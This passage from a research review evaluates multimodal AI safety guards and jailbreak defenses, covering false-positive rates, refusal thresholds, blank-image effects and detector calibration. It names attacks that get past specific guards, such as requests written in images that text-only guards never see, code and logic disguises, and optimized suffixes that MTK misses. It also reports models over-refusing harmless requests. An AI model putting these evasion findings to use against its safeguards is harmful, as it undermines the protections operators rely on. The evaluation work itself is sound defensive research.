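For *SafeAtlas-VL*, a different group led by Wang tested its guards on 11 outside benchmark tasks and on SafeAtlas-Bench. The results are F1 scores for detecting unsafe content, without FPRs. F1 changes with the mix of harmful and harmless items, and even on one test set, very different guards can have the same F1. If π is the share of harmful items, then

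F1 = 2π × TPR / [π × (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR].

In SafeAtlas-Bench, 60% of the requests count as unsafe. A guard that flagged every request would have an F1 of 75%. A guard that flagged 60% of the unsafe requests and none of the safe ones would have the same F1, and many operators would be happy to use it. Five of the ten rival multimodal guards score below 75% on these requests. Without their FPRs, readers can't tell whether those guards flag sparingly or are poor at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

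Half the images count as unsafe, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 66.7%. Nine of the ten rival guards score lower, as does the smallest of the new guards, SafeAtlas Guard-2B, at 50.0%. If the table included this baseline, readers would not take an F1 of 65% as evidence of skill.

Thresholds add a further difficulty. The SafeAtlas guards give a continuous risk score from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, picking the one with the highest F1 on that benchmark's official validation data if it had any. Otherwise they set the threshold with SafeAtlas-VL's own validation set. The thresholds range from 20 to 65:

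| Threshold | Outside benchmark tasks |
|---|---|
| 20 | HarmBench prompts, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails-V requests and responses, SPA-VL responses, VLGuard, LLaVAGuard |
| 25 | HarmBench responses, HarmImageTest |
| 35 | SPA-VL requests |
| 65 | OpenAI Moderation |

Choosing thresholds on validation data is sound practice, but these results depend on knowing which benchmark each request came from. A request with a risk score of 40 counts as unsafe on VLGuard and safe on OpenAI Moderation. A deployed service doesn't have that information, so it would need a single threshold or a rule for choosing one. On the five-level scale, a score of 25 corresponds to "safe leaning disputed", the second-safest level, so on seven of the 11 tasks the guard flagged some content that it had rated on the safe side of the scale. Thresholds that low might cause many false alarms on ordinary traffic, but an F1 score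 can't show whether they do.

The rival guards kept their built-in decision rules, so only the new guards benefited from tuning. The paper's ablation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The largest SafeAtlas guard averages 81.2% over the 11 tasks, 4.4 points more than the best rival that covers all of them. Versions trained to output only one of the five levels average between 77.9% and 78.7%, so more than half of the lead came with the continuous score and its tuned thresholds. Some of that gain may be due to better training of the score rather than to tuning. The versions without a continuous score still beat the best rival by one or two points, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

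SafeAtlas-Bench also has a problem with its reference standard, because its labels for requests and responses combine the outputs of three existing guards, Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4. The benchmark then scores two of these guards against those labels as competitors to the SafeAtlas guards, which is the incorporation bias that medical reviewers warn about. The SafeAtlas guards were trained on labels made the same way, so their F1 of about 95% on requests partly measures how well they reproduce the labelling method's results.

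Human checks support the labels as a broad ordering of risk. In pairs of items at least two levels apart, people judged the lower-labelled item riskier only about 6% of the time. But when five people placed 600 items on the scale directly, their most common answer matched the original label for 52.5% of items and the guard's prediction for 59.8%. Because the labels matched human judgment less often than the guard's predictions did, the benchmark is a weak basis for ranking guards whose scores are a few points apart.

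### The case for simple scores

Benchmark designers have good reasons to prefer a single number. Jia and colleagues point out that results from papers on multimodal jailbreaks are hard to compare because the papers have used different rival methods, defenses and evaluations. A filter, a safety prompt and a fine-tuned model work differently, but an evaluator can calculate an ASR for all of them from their replies, while an AUROC requires a score that many defenses don't have.

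F1 has similar practical advantages. It works with yes-or-no verdicts, and because earlier papers on guards used it, researchers can add new results to existing tables. It is also harder to game than recall, since false positives lower it.

Wang and colleagues make a related case for Omni-UBench's combined evaluation. They argue that a safety score alone can reward "overly conservative or indiscriminate predictions", citing Qwen2.5-Omni-3B as an example. Their main table has dozens of results for each of 15 systems, and few readers would weigh them all. A composite at least prevents a guard from topping the leaderboard by flagging everything.

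These arguments strongly support publishing a simple score, but they give little reason to publish it alone. A refusal rate on harmless requests is as easy to calculate as an ASR, and it works for the same range of defenses. Running the harmless requests and judging the replies adds little work compared with running 13 attacks. Omni-UBench already reports the separate rates, so anyone who disagrees with its composite can calculate another. Users of OmniSafeBench-MM would have to run new tests first, but its open, modular code should make harmless requests fairly easy to add.

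### Examples of better reporting

Some papers report more of the error rates an operator needs. The survey of text guards by Wang, Ji and colleagues gives each guard's miss rate as well as the attack success rate, and the household-robot benchmark gives a false positive rate for every guard.

*TERM* reports both over-refusal and defense success for every method. It uses seven attacks and two sets of harmless questions that sound risky, XSTest and OKTest. Here are some of its results for Llama-3.1-8B.

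| Defense | Attacks stopped | Harmless questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.14% | 5.60% | 32.54 |
| Surgical | 75.71% | 17.63% | 58.08 |
| CAST | 63.43% | 5.00% | 58.43 |
| AdaSteer | 91.86% | 2.13% | 89.73 |
| TERM | 97.00% | 1.43% | 95.57 |

The last column is the paper's overall score, which amounts to the Youden index if stopped attacks count as true positives. Surgical and CAST score almost the same, although Surgical refuses more than three times as many harmless questions. Like other composite scores, this one hides such differences, but that matters little here because the table also includes both of its components.

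Having both rates also lets readers check the headline claim. TERM stops the most attacks and has the lowest over-refusal on all three main models. It stops about 3 to 7 percentage points more attacks than the next-best method, but its lead in over-refusal is sometimes tiny. Out of 550 questions, the percentages correspond to 8 refusals by TERM and 12 by AdaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B, and to 38 and 40 on Gemma-2-9B. The sensible reading is that, on those two models, TERM stops more attacks than AdaSteer without a measurable increase in over-refusal.

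On a smaller model, Gemma3-4B, TERM raised the share of attacks stopped from 42.71% to 63.29% and over-refusal from 8.67% to 11.74%. It therefore stopped about 36% of the attacks that had previously succeeded and refused about 3% of the harmless questions that the model had previously answered, which easily beats the random-refusal baseline. Nobody could make this comparison for the defenses in OmniSafeBench-MM.

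*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, a guard for images and text that gives a probability of harm in one step. The paper compares it mainly with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Their average F1 scores on harmful responses are almost the same, at 77.3% and 76.6%. But when Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, as an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms might, the reasoning guard kept about 10% of its recall.

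The cause is the distribution of the rival guard's scores. After the guard writes out its reasoning, 99.8% of its scores are practically zero or one, so its ROC curve has hardly any usable points apart from its normal operating point. If a guard like this has an FPR of 10%, an operator who needs 1% could do little better than ignore nine in ten flags at random, which would also discard nine tenths of the true detections. An F1 score measured at the normal operating point does not reflect this limitation.

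Na's paper describes ResponseGuard's scores as smooth and well calibrated, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. That should make a strict threshold workable, but the paper's discussion of the 1% limit doesn't give ResponseGuard's recall at that limit. Recall can't be inferred from good calibration, since a calibrated guard may still assign middling probabilities to most attacks.

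A separate test gives both error rates for ResponseGuard when it checks a reply sentence by sentence. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. If 1% of answers were harmful, only about 3% of the interruptions would stop harmful answers. Na chose this threshold to catch harm early, and says that a service that can tolerate few false alarms would choose a different one. Because the paper reports the 28.5%, operators can see how far this threshold is from one they could use. Na also advises treating the benchmark scores as relative comparisons, not as rates to expect in deployment.

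A sweep over a defense's settings shows how much usefulness is lost as protection increases, which a single pair of rates can't show. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful requests being answered. Its defense estimates how risky an input is, then leaves it unchanged, adds examples of safe behaviour or refuses. A training parameter, μ, sets the weight given to safety relative to usefulness. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, with usefulness measured as an average score on general benchmarks.

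| Setting | ASR, image attacks | ASR, text attacks | ASR, mixed attacks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 57.65% | 53.08% | 58.53% | 72.1 |
| μ = 0.7 | 25.61% | 24.39% | 28.00% | 71.5 |
| μ = 1.0 | 23.80% | 22.09% | 24.71% | 70.1 |

Raising μ from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers the ASR by another two or three points but also lowers usefulness by 1.4 points, more than twice the total loss up to 0.7. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.7 as the default for this reason. They also used the same detector and thresholds on all three attack datasets, which is closer to how a real service would work than SafeAtlas-VL's separate thresholds.

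The usefulness column is the weak point, because a score on general benchmarks can stay level while over-refusal rises. The same doubt applies to the scores of the four rival defenses in the paper's main comparison, which range from 69.7 for ECSO to 71.6 for a method that adds examples of refusals. Refusal rates on harmless requests that sound risky, measured at each setting of μ and at several strengths of each rival, would show whether the new defense is better throughout or only at the settings chosen for the table.

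## Controlled experiments on what makes refusals rise

A defended system may refuse more attacks than an undefended one because it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it refuses more of everything. If a guard sits in front of the model, the extra refusals may come from either the guard or the model. The refusal rate alone isn't enough to separate these explanations. Several experiments from the second half of 2026 separate them by keeping the requests fixed and changing one part of the system or its input.

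### A blank image and the refusal threshold

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how refusals change when a user attaches a blank image. They used 17 open vision-language models, five of them with reasoning mode both off and on, for a total of 22 settings. In each setting, they sent 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard subset and 655 harmful requests, once as text alone and once with a plain white image. None of the requests mentioned an image.

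The blank image changed the criterion, c, in 17 of the 22 settings, counting only changes whose 95% interval excluded zero. Ten settings became stricter and seven became looser. The table shows eight of the 17. A negative change in c means the model refuses more.

| Model | Harmless refused, text → blank image | Harmful refused, text → blank image | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
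| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 5.8% → 23.0% | 71.0% → 89.2% | −0.76 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% | −0.52 | −0.47 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.5% → 27.8% | 95.4% → 89.6% | +0.26 | −0.32 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | +0.29 | −0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (VLGuard's "Clean" version) | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
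| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% | +0.95 | +0.36 |

In 14 settings, refusals of harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction. A shift in the refusal threshold would produce this pattern. Discrimination, d', showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. Pixtral doesn't fit the pattern well. The image halved its refusals of harmful requests but barely changed its refusals of harmless ones, so Pixtral mainly lost discrimination, although the study counts it among the looser settings.

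Adding a blank image also removes most of the difference between InternVL and Kimi, the two models compared earlier. With text alone, InternVL looks much stricter. With the blank image, InternVL refuses 89.6% of the harmful requests and 27.8% of the harmless ones, while Kimi refuses 89.2% and 23.0%. An operator who chose InternVL for its text-only refusal rate would therefore see almost none of that extra strictness when users attach pictures.

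An evaluator who sent Qwen3-VL-2B only harmful requests would conclude that the blank image made it safer, because refusals rose from 90.1% to 96.8%. The harmless requests lead to a different conclusion:

d' with text alone = z(90.1%) − z(40.0%) = 1.287 + 0.253 = 1.54

d' with the blank image = z(96.8%) − z(74.1%) = 1.852 − 0.646 = 1.21

The blank image separated harmful from harmless requests barely better than random refusal would have, and worse than a lower threshold would have. It raised refusals of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%. To produce the same rise at random, the model would have to refuse 57% of the requests it was going to answer, which would bring its refusals of harmful requests to about 95.7%. With the blank image it refused 96.8%, or about seven more of the 655 harmful requests. If the model had kept its original d' and only lowered its threshold to reach the same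 74.1%, it would have refused about 98.6% of the harmful requests.

Unequal variance could explain part of the fall in d', but it doesn't affect the coin-toss comparison. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the extra refusals with the image amounted to 55% of the harmless requests the model had previously answered and 52% of the harmful ones, so they were no more selective than a coin toss. Kimi's extra refusals were much more selective, at 18% of the harmless requests and 63% of the harmful ones.

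In the looser settings, the same image helps attackers, who need no skill to attach it. It lowered the LLaVA model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not grade the answers for harm, so the rise in harmful replies could be smaller than the drop in refusals. They recommend comparing any attack that adds an image with this baseline before attributing the attack's success to the image's content.

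### Controls for image content, length and judge

Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the threshold shift from the blank image correlated at 0.97 with the shift from one fixed photograph and at 0.93 with the shift from a rotation of 20 photographs. Zhang and colleagues also varied the size and number of blank images in 17 settings. In the 15 that had shown a clear shift, no variation reversed its direction.

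An image also makes the input longer, so they tested neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. In nine of the 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in two it moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the other four, which include Gemma-3-12B, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so length could explain the shift.

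The result doesn't seem to depend on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of about 86,000 replies and found a clear shift in 18 settings, compared with 17 for the first. In the 16 settings where both judges found a clear shift, it went in the same direction. After correction for 22 comparisons, 16 of the original 17 shifts remained clear.

Tests inside the models suggest that the image acts on the decision to refuse. In 19 settings, the image came after the request. These models process a prompt from left to right, so a later image can't change how they encode the words of the request, but the threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the image to 100 harmless requests raised refusals from 46 to 82. Blocking later parts of the computation from using the image lowered refusals to 55.

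The researchers then averaged the change that the image made to a model's internal state and added that average to the same model's state on requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect. The internal evidence is incomplete because a known refusal signal moved with the image in only three of five models. The researchers also don't explain why some models become stricter and others looser, and they tested only open models and English requests from one benchmark.

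### Whether the text alone decides

A month before the blank-image study, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". They tested ten open models with harmless queries, a neutral query and 472 harmful queries, each under eight image conditions. With no image, the models refused harmful queries 78 to 97 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Adding a blank image to the harmful queries changed their refusal rate by at most ten percentage points.

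Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. Li and colleagues kept a harmful request only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, and drew harmless queries from a pool that models almost always answered. Few such requests lie near the refusal threshold, so a moderate shift changes few decisions. Li and colleagues say their conclusions apply to this kind of request.

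Their own tables show the same shift. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 85.6% to 95.6% on harmful queries and from 6.1% to 15.3% on harmless ones. Those rates imply a change in c of −0.58, compared with −0.73 in the blank-image study. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the change is −0.36, compared with −0.52 in that study. An ordinary photograph raised refusals of harmless queries in all ten models, including from 6.1% to 37.1% in Qwen3-VL-2B and from 1.8% to 19.2% in Gemma-4-31B.

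The word "primarily" is defensible, because even in the blank-image study, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rates on harmful and harmless text differ by 50 points, while the image raises the refusal rate by at most 34. But the conclusion doesn't justify testing with text alone, because a false positive rate measured that way can be several times too low for a service that accepts images.

The main experiment by Li and colleagues also doesn't separate discrimination from threshold. In each model, they disabled between 48 and 130 neurons that they had linked to refusing harmful text, and refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 43 points. Disabling the few neurons they had linked to harmful images changed refusals by only about one point. Both results concern harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models became worse at recognising harm or only less willing to refuse.

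### System prompts

Operators change system prompts far more often than models, and these changes too mostly affect the threshold. The November 2026 study by Gupta and Tanwisuth, cited earlier for the difference between "answer" and "refuse" prompts, also varied how precisely each prompt stated its rule. A vague prompt only named a priority, such as safety. An explicit prompt gave conditions for applying it, and the most detailed version also included instructions for doubtful cases.

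Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with the most detailed. Average d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 in the same order, with no significant differences. A model with these average values would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones with a vague prompt, and 80% and 5.8% with the most detailed. This change is much better than refusing extra requests at random, but a model can achieve it by lowering its threshold, without getting better at recognising harm.

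The study measures each effect's size with partial eta-squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Share of variation in c | Share of variation in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 94% | 91% |
| Kind of system prompt | 29% | 8% |
| Precision of the prompt | 19% | 1% |

An operator who wants better discrimination would therefore probably gain more from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt. The contrast between c and d' held when Gupta and Tanwisuth used only the ten open models, each tested on 850 requests, and when they used only the 28 requests that all 13 models had received. Only eight of those 28 were harmful, so the d' values for the three proprietary models, including 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are very uncertain.

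The labels are a weakness of this study. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the replies without seeing the requests, and other judges settled disagreements between its three attempts. One human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 replies. Agreement was higher on refusals (18 of 21) than on replies that offered a safe alternative (5 of 27).

The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. Prompts that told models to clarify raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. If some of these questions were responses to harmful requests, the scoring would make those prompts look worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than they were.

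### Splitting refusals between guard and model

A guard and the model behind it can both refuse, and most papers publish only the combined result. *0%, 45%, or 99%*, published by Zhang and colleagues in August 2026, shows that an evaluator can separate the guard's refusals from the model's without sending any new requests. Haoyu Zhang is the first author of both this paper and the blank-image study.

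The method relies on how a blocking guard works. When it blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so no refusal can come from both. The evaluator first counts the stored replies that match the fixed message exactly, which are the guard's refusals. A judge then labels refusals among the remaining replies, and those are the model's. The guard's share is

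guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals).

The match has to be exact because a search for similar wording would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks. An evaluator who runs the guard knows its message, so they can make the first count without a judge.

Here are the results for WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B, with 100 harmful requests in each row. In the last two rows, the attacker disguises the requests as a code-completion task.

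| What WildGuard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share | ASR with guard | ASR without guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence, with the request written in an image | 0 | 91 | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 | 34 | 45% | 48% | 57% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | 1 | 99% | 1% | 57% |

The last two rows use the same guard, model and attacks, and differ only in the text that the evaluator gave the guard. Across two models and two kinds of disguise, the guard's share was 41% to 45% when given what the attacker sent and 99% when given the original request, which a deployed guard would never receive. Zhang and colleagues designed this analysis after collecting the data, but then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations.

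The guard's share and the TPR are different measures. In the second row, the share is 45% and the TPR is 28%. ASR fell from 57% to 48%, a relative fall of 16% that was not statistically significant. These numbers can't simply be added up because, in the full count of outcomes, 13 of the model's replies counted as both refusals and harmful, since they refused and then partly answered.

A high share doesn't mean the guard prevented much harm, either. WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly typed harmful requests in front of both InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, for a share of 100% with each model. It lowered the ASR by 5 points on InternVL3, which already refused most of the requests, and by 45 points on Pixtral. Zhang and colleagues state that the share divides up refusals and does not measure harm prevented.

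Separating the guard's refusals from the model's is most useful when two systems have similar totals. When requests were written in images, InternVL3 with the multimodal guard GuardReasoner-VL refused or blocked 100 of 100, and InternVL3 with the text-only Llama Guard 3 refused or blocked 91 of 100. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but Llama Guard produced none, so all 91 came from InternVL3. If an operator kept Llama Guard and replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral, refusals would fall from 91 to 34.

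### Guards that never receive the words

Text-only guards blocked none of the harmful requests written in images, which might mean they are poor detectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested harmless requests, both typed and written in images. Each figure below is the number of requests blocked out of 100.

| Guard | Form of request | Harmful | Harmless, hard | Harmless, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
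| WildGuard | Typed | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | In an image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Typed | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | In an image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Typed | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | In an image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

For requests in images, the text-only guards received the same placeholder sentence every time, so they would give every request the same score and couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They block none of these requests, which puts them at the lower left corner of the ROC graph. Lowering the threshold could only move them to the upper right corner, where they would block everything. More training on harmful text wouldn't help, because none of the harmful text reaches them.

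GuardReasoner-VL can read the images, and its error rates are similar for both forms of request. But it blocks 11% of the ordinary harmless requests in images. If 1% of requests were harmful, only about 8% of its blocks would be correct. The ordinary requests come from OR-Bench, so they may sound riskier than everyday traffic, and Zhang and colleagues caution against relying on the exact rates for harmless requests. Even so, the low ASR reported earlier for Pixtral behind this guard does not reflect the guard's false positive rate, which many services would find too high.

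Llama Guard 3 has the best balance on typed requests, with one false positive in 100 ordinary requests. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the true rate may still be too high for a large service.

### What a defense may read during an evaluation

Which version of the request an evaluator uses also matters for defenses that don't block anything. ECSO, for example, puts the user's request into the prompts it uses to check the model's first answer and to write a replacement. When an attack disguises a request, the evaluator has both the original and the disguised version and must choose which one to insert, while a deployed defense has only the disguised version.

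Whether a defense's prompts contain the original request or the disguised text can determine whether the defense appears to work. Without an image, ECSO returns the model's first answer unchanged. When ECSO's prompts contained the original request, attaching an unrelated image to code-style attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowered the ASR under ECSO from 68% to 5%. When they contained the disguised text, the ASR fell by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues collected those two results on different days. When they collected both again in one campaign, the fall with disguised text was 11 points, still not significant. In six of the seven combinations of model and attack that they compared, using the original request exaggerated the benefit by 18 to 60 points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

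They repeated the comparison on InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B with three defenses and two kinds of disguise. The table gives the range of percentage-point drops in ASR compared with no defense. SemanticSmooth paraphrases the prompt several times and chooses among the replies by majority vote.

| Defense | Defense reads the original request | Defense reads the disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 38 to 59 | 9 to 20 |
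| ECSO | 8 to 38 | −4 to 7 |
| SemanticSmooth | 2 to 57 | 4 to 58 |

None of ECSO's four results with the disguised text was significant. WildGuard still helped, but much less. SemanticSmooth's results hardly changed, because it paraphrases the disguised text in both cases and uses the original only to choose among replies it has already generated. It worked very well against the code disguise and poorly against the logic disguise, whichever version the evaluator used.

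Giving the original request only to ECSO's harm check changed the ASR by no more than 4 points in either direction, although the researchers had predicted that the request would mainly improve this check. Giving it only to the last step, which writes the new answer, lowered the ASR by 18 and 26 points against the code disguise. At that step, the model was responding to a plain harmful request, which it could easily refuse, instead of the attack. The large benefit therefore came mostly from this substitution, and the test gives no evidence that ECSO became better at detecting the attack.

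Careful researchers can make this mistake without noticing. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other evaluation projects and one widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the original request next to the text the attacker sends, without marking which is which. They found no other published result inflated in this way, so the error doesn't appear to be widespread, but the evidence points to a risk in how benchmarks store attacks. Storing the two versions in separate, labelled fields would remove most of the risk, and one of the four projects already does this.

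The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its direction. The experiment on open models covers two models, two disguises and three defenses. In an independent repeat, WildGuard was again the most affected and SemanticSmooth the least, but one of ECSO's four gaps fell from 23 points to 10.

### Unrelated images and harmless requests

The comparison on Gemini reuses results from an earlier analysis. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, reported that an unrelated "decoy" image made ECSO much more effective, lowering ASR by up to 73 points. *0%, 45%, or 99%*, which has most of the same authors, rescored the stored replies with a stricter judge, and the largest fall became 63 points. It also relabeled all the ECSO results as cases in which the defense had read the original request. The decoy paper's main result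 is therefore not evidence that attaching an image would help a deployed ECSO.

The decoy paper's results on harmless requests are not affected, because those requests were not disguised. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests hosted models refused with no added defense. The image contained a typed caption about a mountain landscape.

| Model | Text alone | With the unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
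| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 62% |

These models complement the blank-image study, which tested only open models. All five refused more harmless requests with the image, although the rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash could partly be chance because the test used only 100 requests. The image changed the ASR of disguised attacks on the same undefended models by between −9 and +1 points. These figures can't be used to calculate d' because the harmful requests were disguised and the harmless ones were not. They do show that an image can make a service much worse for ordinary users while adding little protection against these attacks.

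The kind of image mattered more for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for most of the open models. In a follow-up test, Zhang and colleagues found that it refused 62% of harmless requests with a blank image and 79% with the caption.

SAGE reduced both kinds of error on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the unrelated image was attached. SAGE is a protective prompt that tells the model to check each request for hidden harm. In this combination, it lowered refusals of harmless requests from 62% to 22% and also made disguised attacks succeed less often. On the same model with text alone, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 14%. On GPT-4o mini with the image, it raised them from 20% to 88%. Whether SAGE is a good defense therefore depends on the model and on whether users attach images.

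Zhang and colleagues also tried attaching the image only when a detector flagged a request as disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 77% of harmless requests when the image was always attached and 11% when it was attached only to flagged requests, the same as with no image. The detector flagged at most 1% of harmless requests. It caught nearly all the code-style attacks but only 12% to 16% of those written as logic problems, so most logic-problem attacks were sent without the image. The paper probably overestimates the protection even against code-style attacks, because the ECSO prompts printed in it contain the original request.

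If attaching an image changes the model's own threshold for refusing, that change could be mistaken for an effect of ECSO. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues tested InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B without a defense. When an image was attached, refusals of harmless requests rose 7 points for InternVL3-8B and fell 2 points for Pixtral-12B. Neither change was significant, and they concluded that an attached image has no measurable effect on these models' own refusals.

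The later blank-image study contradicts this for Pixtral. As in the control, Pixtral's refusals of harmless requests barely changed, but its refusals of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8%. The control missed this drop because it used only harmless requests. The ECSO result still holds, because an increased willingness to answer harmful requests can't explain a fall in attack success.

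## Tests of detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

Most of the systems in these experiments only refuse or answer, so an evaluator has to infer their thresholds from their refusal rates. A detector with a graded score lets an operator decide beforehand what share of harmless requests to block. Several recent studies test detectors with this false-positive rate fixed, and the detectors often do far worse than their AUROCs suggest.

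### How the test works

An evaluator chooses a target FPR, such as 1%, and sets the threshold so that the detector flags that share of a calibration set of harmless requests. They then keep the threshold fixed and measure the FPR on other harmless requests, ideally from the service's own users, and the TPR on each family of attacks (those built by the same method).

With 1,000 calibration requests and an FPR budget of 1%, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score, and the true FPR on requests of the same kind will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The error can be much larger if live requests differ from the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues use the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its FPR on different traffic.

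### Thresholds from curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC*, published in November 2026, tested four detectors that read a model's internal computation, with a perplexity filter for comparison. The first is HiddenDetect, the hidden-state check introduced earlier. The second, GradSafe, uses gradients, the changes that training on a request would make to the model's parameters, and compares them with those for known unsafe requests. The third is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states.

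The fourth, MTK, compares each request with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer of the model, it ranks the bank by distance from the request and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. Harmless requests should stay close to harmless prompts at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to move between the two groups. An anomaly detector fitted only to harmless prompts converts the sequence of averages into a score.

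Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They first set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. With these thresholds, MTK's FPR on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The table gives the results for Llama-2, with detection rates averaged over twelve attack families.

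| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK detects the most attacks with the Dolly threshold, but it also flags almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. With the ToxicChat threshold, which brings every detector's false-positive rate close to 5%, MTK falls to third.

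With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a measured FPR to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the thresholds set on Dolly gave an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations.

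MTK and the linear probe exceeded the false-positive limit partly because their reference data include other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore score as unusually safe, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't have this overlap, but they also exceeded the limit on ToxicChat with all four models.

### High AUROC and almost no detection

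Some near-total failures do not show up in averages over attack families. The next table shows MTK's detection rate at the ToxicChat threshold, with its AUROC in brackets. SAA wraps a request in a fixed template and adds an optimised suffix, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, and DrAttack splits the request into pieces.

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
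| Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
| Mean of all twelve | 57.0% (0.935) | 74.2% (0.962) | 60.8% (0.943) | 55.4% (0.912) |

On Llama-2, MTK flags only 11.4% of SAA prompts, although it ranks them above harmless ones 94.2% of the time (an AUROC of 0.942). The equal-variance formula would predict a TPR of about 73% from that AUROC, but it fails here because the SAA prompts have nearly identical scores, just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the measured FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would raise the TPR to 100%. An operator can't rely on such a small margin, since sampling error in the calibration set could move the threshold to either side of those scores.

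The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so the suffix caused most of the misses on those two models.

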